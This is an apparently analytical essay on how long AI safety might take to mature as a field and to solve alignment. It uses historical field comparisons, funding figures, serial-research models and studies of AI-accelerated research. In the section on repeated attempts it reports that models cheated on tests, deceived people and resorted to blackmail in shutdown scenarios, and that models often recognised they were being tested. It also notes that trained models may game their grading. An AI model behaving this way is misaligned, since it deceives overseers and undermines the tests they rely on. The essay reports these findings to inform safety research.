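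That would be a big change for a field with 20 researchers. But the elasticity was estimated mostly from technologies that already had departments and supervisors, and a new field may have nobody to supervise the students. The method also depends on Congress not knowing better than the department which technologies are about to advance. And some of the extra students might otherwise have written dissertations on other subjects. That would be fine for a funder who wants to build one field, but it would not increase the total number of scientists.

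Scientists respond to losing funding as well. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) found that American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues had more trouble getting funding once relations between the two countries worsened, and tended to change their topics. Those who changed topics lost less funding than those who didn't. A young field whose main funder leaves could therefore lose people quickly, even if they still believe in it.

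Generous funding may not make researchers work faster. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a national sample of academics how hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms would affect their work. Larger and longer grants both made them less concerned with speed, presumably because they no longer had to race for the next grant. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. A new field that relies on young researchers without permanent jobs might need to offer them job security before long grants would lead them to take more risks. These are survey answers, though, and researchers may behave differently with real money.

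None of these studies measured how long a field took to become established. Together they suggest that money can bring people into a field, that moving established scientists is expensive and often temporary, and that new students may be a better investment if someone can teach them.

### What each comparison implies for AI safety

It is reasonable to expect AI safety's institutions to develop faster with funding than without it. But the ten technology fields all had risk-tolerant funding at some point, so estimates based on them, such as 70% established by year 26, already describe funded fields. An optimist who wants to shorten those estimates because AI safety has funding would have to show that it got its money earlier than those fields did, or got much more of it, and that this speeds up a field's development.

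The optimist can instead argue from quantum computing that one striking result could lead governments to fund the field within two years. The pessimist can reply that nobody knows how to produce such a result on schedule. And if AI safety develops as fusion has, even a rapid increase in funding might produce a large, securely funded field that still hasn't solved its central problem decades later.

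Two or three rich donors are not enough to make a field established, but a reader of Snodin's report pointed out that diverse funding has its own risks. Companies might fund research to influence it, for example to avoid regulation. The field would then count as self-sustaining but could be less useful than a smaller one with a few funders who cared about its purpose.

If AI safety is compared with grassroots fields, the timescale depends much more on public concern. It could be as short as environmentalism's surge in the late 1960s or as long as the decades in which animal advocacy declined. These movements won laws and commitments from companies. Their record offers some hope of rapid change if AI safety mostly needs governments and a few companies to adopt existing precautions. In that case, the 30 to 40 years that a science may need to mature are less relevant. The record is little help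 if AI safety needs a scientific discovery, because the movements did not have to make one.

The choice of comparison also affects the case for AI safety researchers seeking publicity. Mass attention made environmentalism powerful, but early publicity may have driven away scientists whom cryonics and molecular nanotechnology needed.

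## Where AI safety fits among these fields

AI safety has moved between these groups over time. It began with a few people who had little money. A single philanthropic funder then paid for much of its growth, and companies and governments now employ many of its researchers.

### How its class has changed

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It turned to the risks of AI in 2005, the year the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. A public dataset of the field's history, compiled in 2026, has only five entries before 2013, all of them new organisations rather than grants.

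"Grassroots" is the closest label for those years, but it fits only loosely because some of the researchers were based at Oxford. It is also unclear whether anyone was planning a field. MIRI mostly did public outreach until 2013, when it turned to mathematical research.

Funding arrived after a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that produced an open letter on AI's risks. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety research rose from $1.2 million that year to $43 million in 2017, although $30 million of that was one grant to OpenAI. By then people were deliberately building a field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing AI risk in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025, and credits much of the growth to recruitment and training. 80,000 Hours helps people move into this work, so it may overrate the effect of recruitment and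 training, but it acknowledges that public interest in AI drove some of the growth.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made AI a political issue, and the British and American governments set up safety institutes the following year. Researchers account for 56% of the dataset's events up to 2013 and 29% from 2024 onwards, when companies account for 26% and governments 24%.

| Years | Main money | Who was planning |
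|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014 | Very little on record | A few founders |
| 2015–2022 | Philanthropy, above all Open Philanthropy | Funders and training programmes |
| 2023–2026 | Philanthropy, governments and companies | All three, with different aims |

The class a forecaster chooses for AI safety partly determines the starting date. AI safety took 15 years to attract its first big donor if it is treated as a grassroots field and counted from 2000, but it had government institutes within eight years if it is treated as a planned and funded field and counted from 2015. Law and economics likewise took either 44 years or seven, depending on the class and starting date. The worst choice is to count from 2000 and then compare the result with funded fields, because this makes funding look less effective by including 15 years in which there was hardly any.

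### Money and people in 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still the largest funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. At the average pace projected for 2026, it commits as much in about five and a half months as the Hartford Foundation had put into geriatrics by 2012, before adjusting for inflation. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

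Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects estimates for 13 funders, which show how much the field still depends on Coefficient. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes the whole of two grant programmes.

| | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| The other 12 funders | $157m | $852m |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

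The fall in Coefficient's share from 72% to 54% is uncertain. The $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, stated a target of $200 million on a hiring page that it has since taken down. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing and Longview gave $60 million, as it did in 2025, Coefficient's share would be 68%. Some money is also counted twice because funders give through one another.

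These figures leave out most public money and whatever companies spend on their own safety teams, which nobody has added up. The largest government body working on AI safety is probably Britain's AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year. Its parent department, DSIT, reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models.

According to the best available count, about 400 people worked at AI safety organisations in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, 600 of whom did technical work. The count is probably too low. A researcher at one Berkeley centre pointed out that it listed ten people at the centre, which had about 18, and that it missed many Chinese groups and academics who don't call their work AI safety. There is no comparable count for 2026, but one estimate that spring was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research training programmes during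 the year, about twice the number counted in 2025. Many of them are beginners, and organisations already struggle to find experienced researchers to supervise them.

### One field or several

The 2026 dataset contains 323 events and sorts the field's work into 18 directions, including agent foundations (mathematical theories of an idealised agent), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests for dangerous abilities, and government policy. Strategy and theory made up 67% of events up to 2013 but only 6% from 2024 onward, while technical safety research rose to about 60%. Most people in AI safety now do work that its founders did not do. MIRI itself gave up research for communications and policy in 2024.

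If a field needs common methods as well as common problems, AI safety is several fields. A mathematician proving theorems about ideal agents, an engineer testing whether a model can break into a computer network, and a lawyer drafting disclosure rules have the same worry but share few methods. The fields are connected because their members share donors, training programmes, an online forum and, often, friends. Some of the fields are very young. In the dataset, the current style of interpretability research begins in 2020 and testing for dangerous abilities in 2022, so a single age for AI safety describes neither.

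One line of AI safety research resembles the fast successes that usually vanish from the record. In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike and others published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. It developed into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which within about five years had become ordinary engineering, a standard way to train commercial chatbots. A keyword search finds 25 papers on it and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and most of the people who wrote them would probably not say that they work on safety. The adoption is impressive, but the technique didn't solve alignment, and Christiano now worries that models trained for high scores learn to game the grading.

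The dataset has selection problems of its own. Its compiler searched recent years in far more detail than early ones, so part of the apparent growth comes from more thorough searching, and the 2026 data cover only six months. It lists 129 people and organisations but only three closures, which suggests that small groups dissolved without being recorded. It also omits a lot of funding. Its itemised grants from all funders total $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026, while Coefficient alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025. A list of directions drawn up in 2026 is also likely to omit any that people tried in 2008 and then forgot.

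### Whether the field is already established

Snodin and Kinniment's test for an established field requires many research groups, steady and varied funding, and a clear identity. AI safety easily has enough groups. Snodin and Kinniment count clean meat as established from 2013, and Snodin mentions a report of 30 labs working on it in 2012. AI safety had nearly 70 technical organisations in 2025.

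The case is less clear for funding. If Coefficient had withdrawn at the start of 2026, the other 12 funders would have been expected to give $852 million, more than all 13 gave in 2025. On the cautious assumptions about OpenAI and Longview, they would have given $462 million, about four-fifths of the 2025 total. That cut would have been painful, but it would not have ended the field. Governments and companies would also have kept paying their own researchers. UK AISI runs a £27 million alignment grant programme with money from Canadian public bodies, Amazon, Anthropic and several philanthropies.

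The loss of funding and institutions has also partly tested the field. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety in 2022 before the exchange collapsed that November. Some grantees had to pay money back. The workforce still almost tripled over the next three years, although FTX was never the main funder and the main funder continued its support. The field also kept growing after the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team it had created to align superintelligence.

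The donors are arguably less varied than their number suggests. Many belong to the effective altruism movement or have close ties to it, so a scandal or a change of opinion there could affect several at once. They also rely on few people to choose grants. Manifund's estimates for the 13 funders add up to about 140 full-time staff, more than half of them at Coefficient. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to give away tens of billions of dollars but depend on very few advisers.

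Identity is the weakest of the three. Researchers disagree about which problems matter most, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability "misguided". But established fields have similar disagreements.

AI safety probably counts as an established field, and 2023 is a reasonable date for when it became one. Snodin and Kinniment treated quantum computing as established from the year the American government announced its interest, and 2023 is the nearest equivalent for AI safety. How long AI safety took to become established then depends on the starting date chosen.

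| Start | What happened | Age in 2026 | Years to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the future MIRI | 26 | 23 |
| 2005 | MIRI turns to AI risk and Bostrom's institute opens | 21 | 18 |
| 2014–2016 | Open letter, first large grants, new centre at Berkeley | 10–12 | 7–9 |

Counted from 2005, AI safety took 18 years, the median for the eight successful technology fields. The match is partly luck, since a different start or end date would break it, but it suggests the pace was not unusual. Snodin and Kinniment count a field from the first deliberate work on its subject, which for AI safety means 2000 or 2005. Bioethics is counted from its first major institute, so it should also be compared with the 2005 date rather than the last row. The last row suits a comparison with law and economics only if that field is counted from the Olin Foundation's programmes. A wait of 30 to 40 years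 would end between 2030 and 2040 if counted from the earliest start date, and between 2044 and 2056 if counted from the latest ones.

If AI safety is an established field, the 33% chance calculated for a 12-year-old field no longer applies to it, and it will probably outlast any one donor. But the ten-field data can't be used to predict whether it will solve its problem in time, since fusion power became established decades ago and still hasn't solved its own.

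### What sets AI safety apart

Snodin and Kinniment might have dropped AI safety from their study, as they did reusable spaceflight, because so much of the work happens outside academia. Transformer, a news site funded mainly by Coefficient, reports that companies and non-profits do more and more of the research, and that until recently most academics dismissed people worried about extinction as "very fringe".

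Researchers inside the companies can study the newest models and pass useful techniques to the people who train the next one. Few scientists in other young fields were so close to the people who could use their results. But the companies also decide what to publish, so their funding makes the field secure but not independent. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared.

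AI also changes while people study it. A biologist can study the same organism throughout a six-year doctorate, but a finding about one AI model may be out of date when the next one appears. The head of Apollo Research, a testing organisation, compares three months at the frontier to three years elsewhere. Many researchers therefore skip journals and post their work online, sometimes on a forum where most readers already share their assumptions.

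This saves time, but it may also leave mistakes uncorrected for longer. One group of critics compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its makers, with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, when enthusiastic researchers read too much into what the animals did. The gap with universities is now narrowing. Students are keen to work on safety, and Coefficient has given $10 million towards an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, is setting up to bring top mathematicians into the field. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

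### The dispute over repeated attempts

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a serious mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct it. A page on the book's website, *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, argues that people would probably solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. If they had three hundred years but no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter, they would very likely agree on a wrong answer, as astronomers did for centuries in holding that the Sun went round the Earth, until Galileo's telescope revealed moons going round Jupiter.

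If this is right, the record of other fields is too encouraging whichever ones we choose. The deadly side effects that held up RNA vaccines occurred in animals, so the researchers could try again. Those fields made many such corrections in the years they took to mature, and a field that can't make them might never mature.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replies in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that AI improves through a series of models, so safeguards can improve along with it. Early in 2025, several companies' models cheated on tests or deceived people, and Leike wrote a worried internal memo. Anthropic then tested its models by having one AI try to provoke bad behaviour, in scenarios such as an imminent shutdown, while another judged the results. The models it released in September and November scored much better than those it released in May. Fairly simple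 additions to the training data nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which had included blackmail.

These are a company's tests of its own products, and Leike calls them "very imperfect". A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic removed training data that had made one model suspicious of tests, and the model became less suspicious and better behaved, which is reassuring. But in an audit of the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, the model thought it was being tested in 16 to 26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1% of real use.

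Others go further than Leike. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because current methods seemed good enough, as saying that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". The reasoning is that new models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly, so no single one will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents in reactors and spacecraft but leave out the reactors and spacecraft that worked. Selecting only failures is survivorship bias in reverse, though their argument requires only one fatal failure. A commenter replied that smooth progress doesn't help because, however gradual the change, people at some point move from failures they can study to one that kills them, and what they learned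 before that point has to hold after it.

I think the commenter has found the real disagreement, which is whether the lessons carry over, and the number of attempts doesn't settle that. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, 90 of which show up while people can still check its work. If each new version removes half of the remaining visible flaws, about three of them are left after five versions, along with all ten hidden ones. More versions would remove the three but not the ten, unless the fixes happened to cover those too, and nobody knows how many hidden flaws a real model has.

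Leike largely accepts this. He describes today's work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce, and says that aligning models beyond that point remains unsolved. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety lab, likewise told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far better than humans. Leike hopes people will only need to align a model about as good as they are at alignment research, which they can still check and which could then take on the harder problem. Progress in 2025 makes aligning such a model look more achievable than it did, but it is much weaker evidence about whether that model could solve the harder problem. Leike also warns that if AI speeds up the rest of AI research too, there may not be much time to solve it.

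## Whether years are the right measure

A table of durations counts Willem van Eelen's decades of part-time experiments with meat the same as decades in which hundreds of laboratories worked full time. A historical timescale applies to AI safety only if a year of research achieved about as much then as it does now. That is doubtful, because more than a thousand people worked full time on AI risk in 2025 and AI systems now do some of the research. The main argument for keeping years as the unit is that some research can't be hurried, however many people join.

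### Work that has to happen in order

Soares thinks much of alignment is like this. In his toy model, every approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study. Each strong newcomer starts a separate approach, so even with a hundred of them, the first solution arrives 30 years after the first researcher began. He calls the model crude and accepts that real approaches take different amounts of time and that each new one shortens the expected wait at least a little.

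How much it shortens the wait depends on how the lengths vary. Suppose n approaches start together, and each is equally likely to take any time between 20 and 40 years. The expected wait for the first success is

20 + 20 / (n + 1) years

A single approach takes 30 years on average to mature. If four start together, the first matures after 24 years on average, and if 19 do, after 21. Adding more approaches never brings the wait below 20 years. Approaches that start later help even less, since a second approach that starts ten years after the first has a one in eight chance of maturing before it.

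Now keep the average at 30 years, but suppose an approach is as likely to succeed in its first month as in any later one. With n approaches, the expected wait for the first success is about 30/n years, so four approaches take about seven and a half. Quadrupling the number of researchers cuts the time to roughly a quarter, even though none of them work together. So Soares's main evidence, that alignment researchers head off in different directions, doesn't show that more of them won't help. To show that, he also needs every approach to take some minimum time.

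Soares suggests that the workable approaches may be visible only to people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier ones, as he thinks has regularly happened in mathematics and physics. That is a plausible reason for progress to take time, but it doesn't establish how many years. He also guesses that good collaborators and support staff could make a leading researcher about twice as fast, which would cut the toy model's 30 years to 15.

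A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, describes the general case. If a share s of a project is serial, n equally good teams need this fraction of the time that one team would need:

s + (1 − s) / n

If half of a 30-year project is serial, four teams take about 19 years, and no number of teams can finish in under 15. One reader asked Soares whether anyone had tried to estimate the serial share of alignment work. Nobody answered with a figure, and this calculation can't produce a date without one.

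### Counting authors instead of years

Another possibility is that fields develop according to how many people work in them. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, tracked nine fields by their number of authors. Plotted against calendar time, the fields grew in very different ways. Plotted against the number of authors, N, the number of co-authorship links between them followed a simple rule:

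links = constant × N^α

If α is 1, doubling the number of authors doubles the number of links, and the average author has as many co-authors as before. If α is greater than 1, the average author has more co-authors as the network grows. In nanotechnology α was 1.36, so the average author had about 28% more co-authors each time the number of authors doubled.

In all nine fields, small separate groups of co-authors eventually joined into one network that connected nearly everyone. Bettencourt and Kaiser compare this to boiling. Liquids boil at different temperatures, but near the boiling point they change in the same way. The nine fields likewise seemed to follow the same mathematical pattern as their groups joined, although the fields were very different sizes when this happened.

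| Field | Authors when the network joined up |
|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 18 |
| Scrapie and prions | 61 |
| Cosmological inflation | 114 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 157 |
| Quantum computing | 171 |
| Cosmic strings | 228 |
| String theory | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 6,285 |

The largest of these numbers is about 350 times the smallest. The slowest of Snodin and Kinniment's eight successful fields took about 13 times as long as the fastest. The two studies measured different events, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think a forecaster would do better by counting researchers instead of years. A field with 1,100 researchers would be past the thresholds for seven of the nine fields but well short of the one for sustainability science.

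In earlier work by Bettencourt, Kaiser and a colleague, cold fusion was the only field whose α was consistent with 1. The field gained authors, but those authors did not become more connected.

A funder may not be able to make a field mature by adding authors, because cold fusion had authors and still failed. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that a network joins up once researchers share questions, concepts and methods that let them work together, which makes the network a sign of a field coming together rather than the cause. A discovery such as Shor's algorithm could attract new authors and give them a common problem at the same time. The nine fields had also all grown large enough to be worth studying, so they are another sample of survivors, with one failure for comparison. A connected network is a modest kind of maturity, since string theorists had one long before any experiment could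 test their theory.

Adding authors also takes time. In their earlier models, new authors spread through a field rather like an infection with an incubation period, because newcomers need training before they publish. Part of enlarging a field is therefore serial.

### Waiting for the founders to leave

The forum comment that gave the figure of 30 to 40 years blamed the delay on young researchers' deference to a field's founders. The physicist Max Planck wrote more bluntly that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

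Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this in the life sciences. From a list of 12,935 elite scientists, they selected the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, half of them at 61 or younger. They used an algorithm that compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords to identify the subfields in which each had recently published. They compared the change in publishing in those subfields after the death with the change in similar subfields whose elite scientists were still alive. This removes fixed differences between the subfields and any trend that affected them all.

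After a star scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more on average. The extra papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and they tended to come from scientists who had not worked in the subfield before. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a star was enough to deter outsiders, so stars mostly did not use their power over grants or journals to keep them away. But fewer outsiders arrived after a star's death when the star's close collaborators could control funding or publication.

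The comment was therefore right that eminent researchers can hold back new ideas, but these results don't support a delay of decades. An 8.6% increase would take outsiders from 100 papers a year to about 109. The new ideas also came largely from people already trained elsewhere, who didn't have to train in the field first. If deference keeps such people out, a funder might be able to bring them in while the founders are still working.

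Azoulay and colleagues studied a huge, settled area of science and warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently, so the findings may not hold for a young field with a handful of founders. AI safety's own record is more direct evidence. Strategy and theory went from most of the field's work to a small part of it in about a decade, while most of the people who had started that work were still alive and taking part in the debate. That change took less than a generation, though newer methods can become popular without being better.

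### Counting person-years

A more direct way to allow for a field's size is to add up the time everyone has spent on it. A forum essay from early 2026 did this for alignment. It started from a chart by Chris Olah of Anthropic that shows how hard alignment might be, on a scale from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in between. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

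| Effort | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | about 3,500,000 |
| P versus NP so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| Alignment so far | 3,600–27,000 |

The essay then compared how far the older efforts had got after the same amount of work. Steam engine safety reached 3,600 person-years in about 1870, with most of the detailed engineering still to do, and 27,000 when it was nearly or completely finished. Rocketry reached those totals between 1945 and 1954, when few people were talking about putting a person on a rocket. The essay suggested that alignment was further along than rocketry was then, but less far along than steam safety. Its guess was that alignment was 10 to 20% done and would probably not be finished in time.

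Counting person-years improves on counting years because it distinguishes one part-time doctor from a thousand researchers. But the numbers are very uncertain. The author got them from chatbots, and for alignment one chatbot estimated 5,300 to 8,700 person-years while another estimated 12,000 to 26,000. The "10 to 20%" is a personal judgement. Combining it with the full range of effort so far implies that alignment will take 18,000 to 270,000 person-years in total.

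P versus NP, one of the problems in the table, has had less work than steam engine safety and is still unsolved, so person-years spent can't measure difficulty. The essay acknowledges this and says that beyond Apollo the scale measures how much a problem needs a new way of thinking that money can't readily buy.

One reader objected that a researcher today gets far more done in a year than one in the 1800s. The author answered that the guess of 10 to 20% was based on the past five years of progress, so it already reflected modern productivity. That is a fair defence of the guess, but not of the comparison with steam engines, which still treats a Victorian boiler inspector's year as equal to a machine learning engineer's. Both completed projects were also successes, and the comparison includes no failed effort of similar size.

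Converting person-years back into a date raises Soares's objection again. If the effort so far is 10,000 person-years and the work is 10 to 20% done, 40,000 to 90,000 person-years remain. A field of 2,000 people would need 20 to 45 years to finish, and a field of 20,000 would need 2 to 4.5 years. The second figure is right only if the work can be divided among ten times as many people without loss, which Soares denies.

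### How much AI speeds up research

AI could shorten research in a way that extra people can't. Running more copies of a model is like hiring more staff, but a model that reasons faster or chooses better experiments also shortens the work that has to be done in sequence.

The best-known measurement comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

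Outsiders can't check the central judgement, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers. Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI help. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, compared with a steady trend since 2023. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, a new technique that people could have invented without help from AI. METR thinks that causes other than AI help probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

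If the doubling is real, it is still much smaller than the gains in some individual tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That figure may overstate progress, since AI may write longer programs or ones that nobody would previously have bothered with. But even if all the code were useful, projects would speed up by less than eight times, because coding is only part of the work. If coding took half of a project's time and became eight times faster, the whole project would go only 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the project would go only twice as fast.

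The most direct evidence about serial time comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The model or person designed the experiments and drew conclusions, and a separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single chip and could not run experiments in parallel.

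Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, it needed about 17 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40 hours. An attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025 and every 14 months before that. At least on these tasks, AI shortened a series of experiments that each depended on the last.

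Yet the quality of the final results showed no such acceleration. It doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, so models were mostly learning to reach good answers sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model label 540 of the AI submissions. It found no component that was missing from the existing literature, and about 1,600 more experiments from the best attempts contained none either. The human experts' submissions also contained no inventions, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little to reward them. Both points weaken the argument pessimists about alignment could draw from this result, that AI won't supply the conceptual advances the field may need.

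Mathematics is a more hopeful example. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of its most famous open problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median AI researcher had expected.

The AI did build on many decades of human mathematics, much as the engineers of genetic circuits built on the invention of cloning. But that earlier work doesn't have to be repeated, and neither does whatever alignment researchers have already worked out.

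### Where the delays go

Saving time at one stage of research can create a queue at the next. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 hypotheses a year and can test 80. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses but doesn't speed up testing, the laboratory still tests only 80, and its backlog grows by 120 a year instead of 20. The laboratory gains only if AI also helps it choose which 80 to test.

AI models also seem to check results less carefully than experts do, judging by the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later discarded any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it had little way of telling real improvements from chance.

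Mathematicians can check a proof they don't yet understand with Lean, a program that verifies it line by line once someone has written it in Lean's language. Alignment researchers have nothing comparable for a claim such as "this model will not deceive people once it is more capable", and much of their work is finding out how to test such claims. So even if AI produced ten times as many proposed solutions, researchers might wait almost as long for one they could trust.

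### Whether safety research speeds up as much

A general acceleration of research would not necessarily help, because it would also bring powerful AI closer. Suppose that, at the old pace, safety research needs W more years and powerful AI is C years away. If AI makes safety research w times as fast and capabilities research c times as fast, safety is ready first only if

W / w < C / c

With W at 15 years and C at 10, safety would be five years late. If safety and capabilities research both went twice as fast, safety would still be two and a half years late. To be ready in time, safety research would need a speedup factor at least 1.5 times that of capabilities research.

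AI may instead speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because it does best where a clear score shows whether an experiment worked, and capabilities researchers have more such scores. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of their tasks, and the models' efficiency fell by roughly half. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts they compared the models with had been able to see their scores. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the most relevant test, tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Almost every model scored close to chance. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while other researchers agreed with them on an estimated 77%.

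These figures have a margin of about ten percentage points, and stronger models have come out since. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Researchers also agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. An AI had written all the proposals, and many may have been about equally good, which would explain some of the disagreement. But if experienced researchers often can't agree on which project is worth doing, it is hard to train a model to choose for them or to tell whether it has chosen well.

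Many safety experiments can run on small models, so a shortage of computing power may slow safety research less than it slows the training of new models. Some safety work also has a clear score, such as making models resist prompts designed to make them misbehave, which is one of the areas TasteVal covers. Faster experiments should help directly there. If most of the remaining alignment work is like this, AI could compress decades of it into a few years, but the evidence so far suggests a much smaller gain if most of it is like choosing between the proposals in TASTE.
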